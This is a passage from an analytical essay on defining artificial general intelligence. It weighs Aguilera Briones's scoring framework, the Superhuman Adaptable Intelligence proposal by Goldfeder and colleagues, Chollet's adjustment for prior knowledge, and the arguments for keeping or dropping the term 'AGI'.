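He applied it to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that a definition based on task performance could support the claim, but definitions based on psychological abilities, efficient learning or DeepMind's levels could not. He couldn't reach a verdict under the economic definition because there wasn't enough evidence about machines replacing workers.

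This could help a government choose a definition by showing what each choice would commit it to. It can't show which definition is correct, and Aguilera Briones doesn't claim it can. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and two officials might give the same definition quite different scores. He says other people need to apply the framework before anyone can consider it validated.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do and also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure SAI by how quickly it learns new skills. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun later expressed a similar idea, paraphrasing the psychologist Jean Piaget as saying that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

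They say that a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, but it isn't clear that SAI is easier to assess than the definitions they reject. They criticise OpenAI's definition because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks, but so would testing whether a system can learn to beat humans at everything. Measuring how fast a system learns still requires someone to choose the tasks. They also leave "useful" undefined and suggest that readers could define it by economic value or social agreement, but people already disagree about those choices when they define AGI.

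Measuring speed alone can also reward a system for what it already knew. Veteran, the card player whose developers had supplied most of what it needed, might master a new card game faster than Novice because it had less left to learn. Chollet's definition corrects for this by accounting for prior knowledge and experience. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that SAI is closest to his definition, but their simpler measure leaves out that correction.

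### The case for keeping the word

Even critics of the term see some use for it. Toner thinks vague words such as "love" and "justice" are useful when they point listeners in the right direction, and "AGI" did this well when it was being contrasted with narrow systems such as spam filters. It still works as the name of a field or an ambition, as Legg first intended.

Another option is to keep AGI as a goal and define it better. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* treats this as a strong opposing view and cites *Levels of AGI* as a thoughtful attempt. Blili-Hamelin and co-authors reply that the term has acquired a cultural meaning that no careful definition can remove, and that people mostly want it as a single goal for the whole field. They admit they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps.

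The best argument for keeping the term "AGI" may be that its replacements have similar problems. Forecasters used "high-level machine intelligence" to be more exact, but it soon had at least three definitions. Toner suggests naming the specific change one means, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. This is clearly better for making predictions. But "fully automated" would need a definition too, and a list of such changes can't replace a short name for the general idea of a machine as capable as a person.

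Gallie thought it was reasonable to keep using a contested word if the competition over it produced something valuable without causing too much trouble. The competition over AGI has produced better tests, including games that models can't learn beforehand and plans to compare machines with representative samples of adults. The disagreement causes little trouble when the word is in a conference title, but it caused much more when the word determined how long OpenAI had to share its revenue with Microsoft, and the companies removed that condition.
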